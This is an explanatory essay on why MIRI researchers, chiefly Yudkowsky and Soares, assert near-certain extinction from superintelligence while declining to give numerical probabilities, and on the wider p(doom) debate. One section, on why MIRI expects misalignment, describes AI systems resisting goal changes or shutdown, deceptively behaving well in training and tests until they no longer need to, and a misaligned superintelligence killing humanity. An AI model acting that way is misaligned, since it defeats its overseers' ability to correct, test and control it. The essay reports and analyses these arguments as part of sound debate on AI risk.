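# Why MIRI researchers state near-certainty about AI misalignment without numerical probabilities

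## What MIRI's researchers claim, and in what words

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive work, including science and strategy. MIRI's researchers think that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They state this with great confidence but usually decline to give a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, objects to the practice of exchanging estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

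Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, the original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky decided that getting such an AI to share human values would be a serious problem in its own right, which researchers now call the alignment problem. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. MIRI worked on alignment for most of the next two decades. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time, and from 2023 they moved much of their effort into public communication and policy. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author. Rob Bensinger, who writes for MIRI, is the first of the six signatories to its main public statement of the argument.

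### The extinction claim

MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on the discussion forum LessWrong that August. Its central claim is that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller written for general readers. It makes the same conditional claim without the hedge. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review in the legal publication Lawfare, quotes the claim: if any group anywhere builds an ASI "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes what Yudkowsky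 and Soares say about the book's title: "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

We will call this the extinction claim. It has two conditions, that somebody builds ASI and that they use something like present methods, and the short title omits the second. The second condition matters because MIRI does not hold that alignment is impossible. The institute expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it worries about, but it could easily see researchers taking several generations to find them. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think anyone has to build ASI in the meantime. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a University of Texas teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped, quotes their remark that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has made a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

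*The Problem* describes the risk of extinction in several terms that differ in meaning. It says AI labs are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction", and it calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building ASI and the "default outcome" if governments do not step in. Near the end, it states without qualification, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." Of these terms, "likely" would be a fair word at 65 percent, "expected" indicates which outcome to prepare for, and "default" mostly describes what happens if nobody intervenes, not a degree of confidence. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, one defender of the piece attributed MIRI's talk of default outcomes to a feeling that nobody can model the years between now and ASI with much confidence. A critic in the same thread did not accept that doom is clearly the default.

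In the book's online supplement, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and that the title does not express "complete certitude". They compare the title to shouting a warning to a friend who is about to drink poison. One says the friend will die, even though a doctor might just conceivably come up with a miracle cure. The title therefore states as certain an outcome that they consider very probable.

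Other MIRI texts are milder, with no steady trend over time. In April 2022, in a post ostensibly written as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable", as Kraus recounts. A year later, in a TIME article quoted in *When It Comes to AI Think Protopia Not Dystopia or Utopia*, he called everyone's death the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances, and "the obvious thing that would happen". A September 2024 briefing (MIRI, 2024) described an "imminent risk of human extinction". Its 2025 replacement, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, called extinction "the default consequence". Yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's policy researchers, said only that failure to solve the safety problems "could lead to" extinction.

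*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt ASI development. It opens with the book's claim, then cites the view of many people that the chance of extinction is around 10 percent, and raises the question of how governments should respond if it were "only" that. This variation seems to depend more on the audience than on the year. Readers of papers addressed to policy specialists have to agree with less up front.

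### Credence, odds and "almost surely"

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. If B is "someone builds ASI with present methods" and E is "everyone dies as a result", the extinction claim is that the conditional probability P(E | B), the probability of E given B, is close to 1. Someone can believe that and also think B will never happen.

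Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims they give a 90 percent probability come true. Measuring calibration requires multiple forecasts, because a single forecast of one event cannot show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

"Near-certain" could describe a probability of 90, 99 or 99.9 percent, and a listener can't tell which the speaker means. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so these probabilities correspond to odds of 9 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. The base-10 logarithms of those odds are roughly 1, 2 and 3, with even odds at 0. On this log-odds scale, 99 and 99.9 percent are about as far apart as 90 and 99, although they look nearly the same as percentages. The scale appeals to people who think about evidence because evidence multiplies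 odds. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Moving from 90 to 99 percent takes evidence with a ratio of 11, and moving from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another factor of about 10.

Mathematicians say that an event happens "almost surely" when its probability is exactly 1. For example, a point picked at random on a line one metre long almost surely misses the exact midpoint, even though it could land there. On the same scale, probability 1 means infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach from a lower starting point. In ordinary speech the phrase is much weaker and leaves room for being wrong. *The Problem* uses neither "almost surely" nor "vanishingly unlikely". Given what Yudkowsky and Soares say about certitude, either phrase can paraphrase MIRI's view only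 in its everyday sense.

### Four propositions

Arguments about MIRI's confidence often go wrong because the two sides have different propositions in mind. There are at least four:

- ASI built with present methods is misaligned.
- It deceives its developers about this.
- It succeeds in killing everyone.
- All of this happens, all things considered, by some given date.

MIRI's words attach to them unevenly.

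| Proposition | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | ASI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals"; the odds of aligning it, if it arrives within a decade, seem "extraordinarily low" | MIRI, *The Problem* |
| Deception | A superintelligent adversary "will not reveal its full capabilities" | MIRI, *The Problem* |
| Killing everyone, given wrong goals | "very likely to cause our extinction" | MIRI, 2025 briefing |
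| The extinction claim as a whole | "expected outcome" | MIRI, *The Problem* |
| The extinction claim as a whole | "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | The book, in Kraus |

MIRI attaches no probability word to deception. It treats deception as something any capable adversary would do, and remarks that even fairly unintelligent humans can lie low until they have a chance at power. *The Problem* argues separately that a misaligned ASI would have a motive to kill everyone and the ability to do it. The ASI would want resources that humans need and would see humans as possible rivals, and it would out-think them as thoroughly as a chess program beats a human player. The document quotes outside researchers' estimates of the risk but gives only one of MIRI's own, "upward of 90%" from the institute's research leadership. That estimate is for a slightly different claim, that extinction follows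 if governments don't mount an aggressive policy response soon, so it also has to account for the chance that somebody builds ASI.

MIRI expects AI systems to be misaligned and deceptive by default. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. MIRI expects this process to instil rough proxies for the intended goals, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. It also argues that a system that is good at long-term projects will treat attempts to change its goals or switch it off as obstacles to get around. If the system also understands that it is in training, the obvious strategy is to behave well until it no longer has to, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. It would then behave well in tests whether or not it was aligned.

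In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger who had called the book overconfident, MIRI researcher Max Harms distinguishes the book's claim about the world from how confident readers should be in it. The claim is that if anyone builds ASI with modern methods, everyone will die. Harms says the book does not argue that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability. He attributes the authors' own pessimism to many years of looking for solutions and finding none, and he thinks a non-expert who finishes one short book as pessimistic as its authors has made an error.

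A claim and a person's credence in it are different things, but the distinction is a weaker reply to the blogger than Harms suggests. Anyone who asserts flatly that everyone will die conveys a high credence, whether or not they state it. One commenter under the post made a similar point, saying that readers of a book with that title can reasonably expect it to explain why the outcome is almost certain.

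### Easy calls and hard calls

The same researchers hedge about timing. *The Problem* says they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The 2025 briefing describes the timeline as "highly uncertain, but probably not long", and says neither two years nor five would be surprising. Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book only that ASI "will predictably be developed at some point", and spend little time on when.

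Yudkowsky and Soares explain the contrast by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls in the book's introduction, in a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. The details are unpredictable in both cases, but nearly all the possible paths lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction an easy call if ASI is built with present methods, and the arrival date of ASI a hard one.

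In the online supplement, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not pretend to be able to make hard calls. They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also point to how badly forecasters have done on AI. In 2021 the community on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049; a year later its estimate was 2037, and a year after that 2033. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. Although Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain about dates, they write on the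 same page that "we know" smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous.

This is why a MIRI researcher can sound close to certain in one interview and much less so in another. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), in Fortune, reports that Soares has not paid into a retirement account for ten years, yet gives only better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. This forecast has a date, so it depends on whether anyone builds ASI in that time as well as on what happens next. To use made-up figures, someone might have 95 percent credence in the extinction claim and see a 60 percent chance that, within the ten years, someone builds ASI with present methods and the consequences follow. Multiplying the two gives a 57 percent chance of extinction within ten years.

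## The case against invented probabilities

Multiplying two made-up figures only produces a third made-up figure. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of arithmetic long before anyone asked him for a p(doom), and his fullest statement of the objection is still his 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He expected it to surprise readers because so much of his writing urged them to reason by the laws of probability.

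### The law and the calculation

Yudkowsky holds that probability theory governs correct reasoning. Its laws determine how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, even when nobody can do the calculation, which is very often the case. His extreme example assumes that the universe contains no source of exponential computing power and that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. P ≠ NP means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check can't be solved quickly. Under these assumptions, some updates on evidence would be too hard even for a superintelligence to calculate, although the correct probabilities would still exist.

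People manage anyway, because evolution gave them ways of handling uncertainty without stating probabilities. A baseball player can chase down a fly ball without assigning probabilities to landing spots, updating them at each glance and calculating the expected value of every possible sequence of muscle movements, and would probably drop the ball if they tried to do all that.

One standard argument for putting numbers on beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person thinks rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and a dry day is also 60 percent likely. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. Yudkowsky accepts all this and says it applies to the baseball player too, but he doesn't think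 it gives anyone a reason to make numbers up. Humans fall for Dutch books because they lack the computing power to avoid them, and inventing a consistent set of probabilities doesn't give them that power. Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy, since two maps of a city can agree with each other and both be wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule is that "numbers should come from numbers". The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), describes a figure that meets this rule. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody has records of civilisations that built ASI, so anyone stating a p(doom) has to pick a figure that seems to match a feeling.

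Yudkowsky objects that putting a number on a hunch gives it authority without making it more accurate. Someone who translates a hunch into "one in a thousand" shouldn't expect such events to happen one time in a thousand, because human brains aren't that well calibrated. The exercise only makes people think they are more Bayesian than they are.

He concedes that putting a number on a feeling can expose an inconsistency, or a conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone), though it may not show how to fix it. He also thinks any real numerical basis is probably better than a vague feeling, since "humans are terrible statisticians". Without one, he writes "maybe", "probably" and "surely" instead of 40, 70 and 95 percent, because he thinks the numbers would look silly and make his judgement worse.

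This argument relies heavily on the comparison to a baseball player, which fits superintelligence poorly. A professional's feel for a fly ball comes from thousands of catches and misses, each with immediate feedback. Nobody has practised predicting what happens when superintelligence arrives. If wordless judgement beats invented numbers because it has been trained by practice, it's unclear why it should beat them here. The narrower point that a number based on a feeling is no more accurate than the feeling still applies.

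### The collider

In 2008, before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, a few people worried that it might destroy the world. Several papers gave different arguments that it couldn't. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks replied that the papers might contain an error or rest on a wrong theory, so some chance of disaster remained and the machine should stay off. Yudkowsky says he would have had no objection to this reasoning if the speaker had stopped there.

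The speaker then gave two probabilities, both guesses "pulled out of thin air". The first was at least 1 in 1,000 that the theory, model or calculations were wrong, and the second was at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of at least 1 in a million, or at least 6,700 expected deaths among the roughly 6.7 billion people alive at the time, which sounds like a serious reason to leave the collider off.

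Yudkowsky objects that the figures give very shaky reasoning an air of authority. He also thinks that a private probability for one machine hides the general rule behind it, which is to ban a physics experiment unless someone can be absolutely certain of the arguments for its safety. He would rather debate the rule openly, because people would then think of past experiments and of everything else the rule would forbid. Finally, he thinks the figures create a false impression that more research could change the verdict. The speaker's side seemed to suggest that a bit more analysis would clear the collider for use, but the objection that "the analysis could be wrong" applies equally to any later paper. Yudkowsky suspected they would have produced the same two numbers whatever physicists had published, and he gave this suspicion a probability of 75 percent, presumably as a joke.

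The point about further research is the best of these, though he overstates it. No paper can eliminate the chance of error, but papers that use independent methods can shrink it. If each of two fully independent safety arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Someone who would have said 1 in 1,000 whether there was one such paper or five was not estimating anything. A good test of any stated probability is whether the speaker would have given a different figure if the evidence had been different.

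Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky describes a conflict in his own judgements. A lottery device with a well-defined 1 in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider does, which suggests he thinks the collider's chance is below 1 in a million. But he says he could not make a million statements, each with as much authority behind it as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world", and be wrong only about once. That suggests the chance is above 1 in a million. He reports the same conflict over a device that destroys the world if the Judeo-Christian God exists. It worries him less than a lottery with odds of 1 in a billion, yet he couldn't make a billion independent statements as fraught as "There is no God" and expect only one error.

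He leaves the conflict between the two judgements unresolved. He isn't happy about it, but he won't change either one until he can see that the change makes him more accurate as well as more consistent.

This is candid, but it weakens his case. Unless his alarm responds to something other than probability, at least one of the two judgements is wrong, and he discovered that only by using numbers to compare them. If he had only had a vague sense that the collider was safe, he wouldn't have noticed the conflict. He is right that finding a conflict doesn't tell him which judgement to correct, but that is a reason to keep investigating, and someone who never quantifies has less to examine.

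### Five objections to p(doom)

The Cosmos Institute traces "p(doom)" to a late-2000s inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong and similar sites. Some people later assumed that Yudkowsky had coined it. One of them, surprised to see him complain about the term on the social network X, reposted the complaint in full on LessWrong as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. In the thread, written sometime between April 2022 and August 2025, Yudkowsky says he spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading "insane made-up" AI timelines at parties. He says that just when they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) to trade instead.

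He wants any such number to be conditional on what people do. Suppose Ana and Ben both say 50 percent. Ana is 99 percent sure that ASI built with present methods would kill everyone, but she sees an even chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it. Ben is 99 percent sure that somebody will build it, and he thinks humanity would then have an even chance of surviving. Both multiply 0.99 by 0.5 and round up to 50 percent. If they state the risk assuming the labs go ahead, Ana says 99 percent and Ben says 50. Ana would put all her money into a treaty, while Ben would fund alignment research because he thinks a treaty is nearly hopeless.

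Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". This can happen even when they estimate the probability given the same event. Suppose two people both put the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if somebody builds ASI. One is sure that a misaligned ASI would kill everyone but thinks there is an even chance that training would produce one. The other is sure that the ASI would be misaligned but thinks humans have an even chance of containing it. If researchers then prove that ASI would be misaligned, the first person's estimate rises to 100 percent and the second person's stays at 50.

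People can also give different numbers when they agree. In November 2025 Liron Shapira, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, asked MIRI's Max Harms for his p(doom). Harms said he kind of hated the meme but, when pressed, answered above 80 and probably below 95 percent if humanity keeps "charging forth" on its current path. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, shared some of Harms's doubts about the question, then said between 90 and 99 percent on the same condition. Shapira's answer was 50 percent, averaged over futures with and without a pause. Shapira and Harms could agree despite the gap of at least 30 points between their answers. If Shapira sees a 60 percent chance that companies charge ahead, and almost no risk otherwise, his 50 percent corresponds to about 83 percent on Harms's condition, which is within Harms's range.

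Harms also objected that humanity controls its own fate, and that probability is the wrong tool for describing a situation one has power over. This seems too strong. A person deciding whether to drive home drunk shouldn't treat the decision as a coin toss, but they can still ask how likely a crash is if they drive. Harms's objection therefore supports giving a probability for each course of action, which Yudkowsky asked for and Harms went on to do.

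Harms also told Shapira that a listener might want any of three numbers. Someone averaging several people's opinions needs Harms's inside view, the estimate he reaches by his own reasoning alone. Someone predicting how he will behave needs his outside view, which also allows for the chance that his reasoning is wrong. Someone trying to learn about the world needs his likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence changed his odds, because his final figure also reflects what he believed at the start.

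Two people who compare only their final probabilities of doom may think they agree even though they judge MIRI's arguments very differently, because they started from different odds. For example, one person starts at odds of 1 to 9 on doom, finds MIRI's arguments powerful, and multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 9, or 69 percent. Another starts at 4 to 1, finds the arguments so weak that they count against the conclusion, and halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

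It is also unclear which event p(doom) refers to. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a January 2024 post, Isaac King lists several possibilities, including AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI killing everyone within 80 to 200 years, and everyone dying soon after somebody builds superintelligence, and says there are about ten more. A commenter under the LessWrong repost had met people who gave a p(doom) of 45 percent, apparently as a rough compromise between a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of AI takeover. A casual listener would take the 45 percent as the chance that everyone dies.

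Conditional probabilities can also mislead. Another commenter pointed out that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have by then, not present ones, so a risk conditional on present techniques could greatly overstate the real one. People will quote the conditional figure as if it were a forecast. The same objection applies to the extinction claim, whose strength depends on how much "anything like present methods" covers.

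A carefully specified probability would answer most of Yudkowsky's complaints so far, but his third objection is more fundamental. He says the numbers in question are "pretty rough log-odds", and that a mind may do itself violence by forcing its intuitions into those terms, which is why he doesn't force his own. He may mean that a feeling that something is very likely doesn't distinguish 99 percent from 99.9, even though the chance that it won't happen is ten times larger at 99 percent. Anyone who writes down one of these figures has committed to a distinction they never felt, and may then reason from it.

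A reply on X blamed Yudkowsky for p(doom), because his 2022 post "Death with Dignity" had described success in terms of remote log-odds. He answered that the post was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. Someone can judge that a policy would double the odds of survival without knowing whether those odds start at 1 to 10 or 1 to 1,000.

The evidence that numbers distort thought is thin, though, and consists mostly of Yudkowsky's report about his own mind. One commenter on the repost had often seen him make this claim but had never read a longer defence of it, and thought the gains in clarity from using numbers outweighed the harm. Another commenter took his side and compared a probability to an average. Two people can each report an average of seven when their underlying figures have nothing in common, and then wrongly believe they agree. This is a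 good argument that numbers can mislead listeners, but it gives no reason to think that the speaker reasons worse after choosing one.

Yudkowsky's fourth objection is that most people haven't had even elementary training in calibration or prediction markets, so a number from them means little. This is fair to say of party guests, but it does less to explain why he gives no number himself, because he has written about calibration since at least 2008. Training also has limits, which he doesn't mention in the thread. Forecasters learn calibration from many questions that resolve quickly, and no such set of questions exists for human extinction. The person who reposted the thread drew a milder lesson, that people should give a range and claim no more precision than they can justify. Harms's 80 to 95 percent is such a range.

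Finally, Yudkowsky says the number functions as "some sort of weird astrological sign" that people announce to show who they are. He thinks this puts pressure on their thinking about the factual questions, which they should consider before guessing the overall outcome. Another commenter had noticed that people with high and low numbers tend to say they should ignore each other.

Some people who like the number value it for roughly the same reason. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, recommends it for sorting employees of frontier AI companies. An employee who says less than 1 percent probably doesn't know the arguments and needs to hear them, while with one who says 80 percent it is more useful to discuss what people in that job should do. The same post says that the number isn't very useful between two people who already know the basics. Shapira compared his question to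 asking how likely it is that the Earth is round. He wanted to check whether the guest was in the right region, which someone who answered below 1 percent would not be. Sorting people this way is quick and sometimes useful, but it rewards them for giving the number their own side expects, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

### The question he would ask instead

Yudkowsky proposes asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" This question would immediately distinguish Ana's view from Ben's. Ana would propose a treaty that stops anyone from building ASI, while Ben might describe a large research programme and safety tests that every developer has to pass.

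One commenter under the LessWrong repost answered it seriously, assuming that nobody can robustly align an ASI even in principle. If human-level AI needs training runs many times larger than today's, the commenter favored a permanent global halt enforced jointly by China and the United States. If someone could reach it by adapting existing models for under $50 million, the commenter thought that perhaps no policy would be enough. The answer shows that the commenter's hopes depend on the cost of training, which a percentage would not have conveyed.

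Other commenters thought the question about preferred policies was badly framed. One, who writes as 1a3orn, asked whether it meant a treaty enforced through the UN, a rule from American regulators, or a plan that the top 20 people at the top 20 labs all somehow adopted. 1a3orn also saw no reason to look for a single policy when several partial ones might be enough together, and worried that the question steers people towards dramatic measures. Someone replied that a package of policies is itself a policy, which is true and answers part of the complaint. It is harder to answer 1a3orn's point that a person's preferred policy depends on their model of AI as much as their p(doom) does, so asking for it doesn't reveal the model directly. The question might work better for building a coalition, which 1a3orn noted seems to be MIRI's focus now.

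The wording has a logical problem as well. A policy is necessary if extinction follows without it. If either of two policies would prevent extinction, neither is necessary, and the question has no answer. Asking "What is the least that would be sufficient?" avoids this problem.

The more serious criticism is that the question treats safety as all or nothing. Every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and one commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves 50 percent, 10 percent, 1 percent or none. A defender thought this was needlessly intellectual, because when someone asks how to fix a door and is told it needs a new hinge, nobody insists that the hinge only has some probability of working. The reply was that doors are much easier to deal with than the future. If someone had asked in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading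 France in the next 50 years, no answer could have been guaranteed to work.

Another reader suggested that "prevent" might mean reducing the danger until it is no longer at or near the top of civilisation's priorities. This reading is sensible, but it still involves a probability, because to say that a policy is enough, a person needs some idea of how much risk it leaves and how much they would tolerate. Yudkowsky's question reveals more than p(doom) does about how someone thinks the world works, and it is more useful to a government. But people still have to estimate a probability to answer it, even though they don't have to state their estimate.

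### Whether confident words escape the same objections

Yudkowsky doesn't claim literal certainty about anything. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, another essay from 2008, he argues that no belief about the world should have a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even a die isn't certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. On the log-odds scale, which he prefers, probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to negative and positive infinity.

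This scale also shows how much information a listener loses when a speaker uses words instead of numbers. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the extinction claim would drop to even odds after seeing evidence that is 9 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure would need evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely. Both might reasonably call themselves nearly certain, but a critic would want to know which they are before deciding whether to argue with them.

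The worry that stating a p(doom) distorts one's intuitions is the only objection that clearly favours words over numbers, because "very likely" doesn't require precision the speaker lacks. MIRI also mostly meets its own demand that such claims state a condition, since its extinction claim is conditional on somebody building ASI. The other objections apply to confident words about as much as to numbers. "Everyone dies" can signal allegiance as easily as "95 percent" can, and two people can both call doom nearly certain while holding different models. MIRI helps by publishing its reasons at length, but it could publish the same reasons alongside a number.

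The calibration objection applies to verbal claims too, because a person who can't produce meaningful probabilities can't produce a meaningful "almost certainly" either. Using words only makes the mistake harder to score. One commenter on the repost thought it strange for Yudkowsky to object to the question of how likely an AI takeover is when he is so opinionated, and in the commenter's view overconfident, about the answer.

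The complaint that invented probabilities carry undue authority also applies to flat predictions in words. An invented 1 in 1,000 sounds like the result of a calculation, and "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" sounds like something the speaker knows. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted his words to convey the uncertainty that he wouldn't put into figures. "Maybe" and "probably" convey it well, but a flat "will" conveys none, so the reader has to find the hedge in the book's online supplement.

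Yudkowsky's own test from the collider essay would be a fairer way to examine the extinction claim than asking for his p(doom). A credence of 95 percent means that he could make twenty claims, each as well supported as this one, and expect to be wrong about once. Critics would group the extinction claim with other bold predictions about unbuilt technologies, and few people could get nineteen out of twenty of those right. Yudkowsky would group it with predictions that an ice cube will melt or a lottery ticket will lose, which anybody could make thousands of times and hardly ever miss. His objections to invented numbers don't help decide which group is right, because that depends on the arguments about AI.

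## The case for stating a number anyway

Many people who share Yudkowsky's worry about AI still think he should give a number. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* discusses whether anyone can assign probabilities to events that don't repeat and are hard to model, and puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20 percent. *Bayesian Mindset*, by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, also recommends giving numbers, but with more reservations. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the LessWrong repost of Yudkowsky's complaints, thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate.

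Alexander and Karnofsky think that even a rough probability helps people check their beliefs for consistency, score their predictions, compare policies and understand each other, though they don't regard such numbers as measurements.

### Checking for consistency

Treating every unprecedented event as 50/50, on the grounds that nobody can give it a meaningful probability, has implausible implications. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests asking people who do this how likely a total nuclear war is in the next 100 years, in the 100 years after that, and at any time in the whole 200 years. By their rule, each answer must be 50 percent. But the chance of a war in at least one century equals the two separate chances added together, minus the chance of a war in both. The chance of a war in both would therefore also be 50 percent, which means that a war in one century would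 practically guarantee a war in the other. Someone who treats the centuries as independent and says 50 percent for each has to say 75 percent for the 200 years.

Yudkowsky doesn't say 50/50, so Wiblin's questions don't refute him. But they show that a person answering in words could say "it's possible" three times and never notice a problem.

Alexander argued more boldly in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that calculating with invented numbers often beats intuition, because the arithmetic is still valid. His main example is a standard puzzle about breast cancer screening. In it, 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 get a correct positive result and about 95 get a false one. A woman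 who tests positive therefore has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80 percent.

Now suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3 percent, three times the true rate. The calculation then gives about 20 percent. That is too high, but much closer than the intuitive answer, which was off by a factor of ten.

In the comments, Alexander said that making up numbers is more accurate only when the errors in reasoning without them are larger than the errors in the numbers. The screening puzzle easily meets this condition, since the doctor guesses only one input, has a fair idea of its size, and knows the right formula. Someone estimating the risk from ASI has to guess every input and has no agreed formula. People may well make large errors when they reason about ASI in words, but nobody knows whether those errors are larger than the errors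 in their numbers.

Consistency checks are still useful. Soares gives better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. If he expects ASI to be the cause, he must also think that somebody will probably build it within that time. He and Yudkowsky say the arrival date is a hard call, which is compatible with leaning one way. But a reader who knew only that extinction was "overwhelmingly" likely and the date "highly uncertain" could not have worked out which way Soares leans.

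### Keeping score

Karnofsky gets a number from a hunch by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if a forecast comes true and nothing if it doesn't. The most a person would pay for the ticket is the lower limit of their credence, and the least they would sell it for is the upper limit. He tried this on whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. Before doing any research, he wouldn't have paid $80 for the ticket or sold it for $20, so his credence was between 20 and 80 percent.

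He thinks the main benefit comes later, when people can compare the forecasts with events. Most people start out "horrifically overconfident", he says, but training can make them well calibrated fairly quickly, and they stop guaranteeing that things will happen. Two people who disagree can bet, or write down their numbers and check back, so that over time everyone can see whose judgement deserves trust.

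Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters that wins contests and makes money on prediction markets. If Samotsvety says there is a 17 percent chance that Congress will impeach the president, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better in the long run than one who uses 38 percent. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the probability of the event. If someone insists it isn't a probability, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

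Karnofsky's ticket doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the $100. Someone sure of doom and someone sure of survival would both sell it for almost nothing.

People can score MIRI's extinction claim only if it turns out to be wrong, because if it is true and somebody builds ASI with present methods, nobody will be left to give MIRI credit. A number would let survivors measure how wrong the claim was. One common scoring rule sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 10, if people survived, a forecaster who had given doom 90 percent would get a penalty of 1, and one who had given it 99.9 percent would get 3. Someone who had only said "overwhelmingly likely" could claim afterwards to have meant either. This seems a decent reason to want a number from MIRI, although scoring wouldn't help anyone decide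 what to do before ASI exists.

### Comparing policies

Probabilities can also show how much an action changes the risk. Karnofsky gives the example of a bill to reduce unemployment. Someone might put the chance that unemployment falls by at least a point within a year at 50 percent if the bill passes and 20 percent if it doesn't. The gap shows how much they think the bill would help. The commenter who thought it crazy to withhold a bottom line also uses numbers this way, estimating the chance of a bad outcome separately for different facts about misalignment and different strategies for reducing the risk. These are close to the estimates Yudkowsky asks for, which are conditional on what people do.

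Karnofsky also wants to separate what people expect from what they value. He couldn't tell from a US House debate on a spending bill whether the two parties disagreed about how the bill would affect future wages or about how much future wages matter. Arguments about ASI have the same problem. Someone who opposes a treaty to halt ASI development may doubt that ASI is dangerous, or may accept the danger but care more about the diseases ASI could cure.

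How much people's values affect the decision to build ASI depends on the probability of extinction. Let p be the chance that ASI built with present methods kills everyone, and suppose the alternative is never to build it. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if extinction is less than (1 − p)/p times as bad as success is good. If p is 10 percent, that ratio is 9, so two people who agree on p could still disagree about building ASI because one thinks extinction is five times as bad as success is good and the other thinks it is fifty times. If p is 95 percent, the ratio is 1/19, and hardly anyone's values would favour going ahead.

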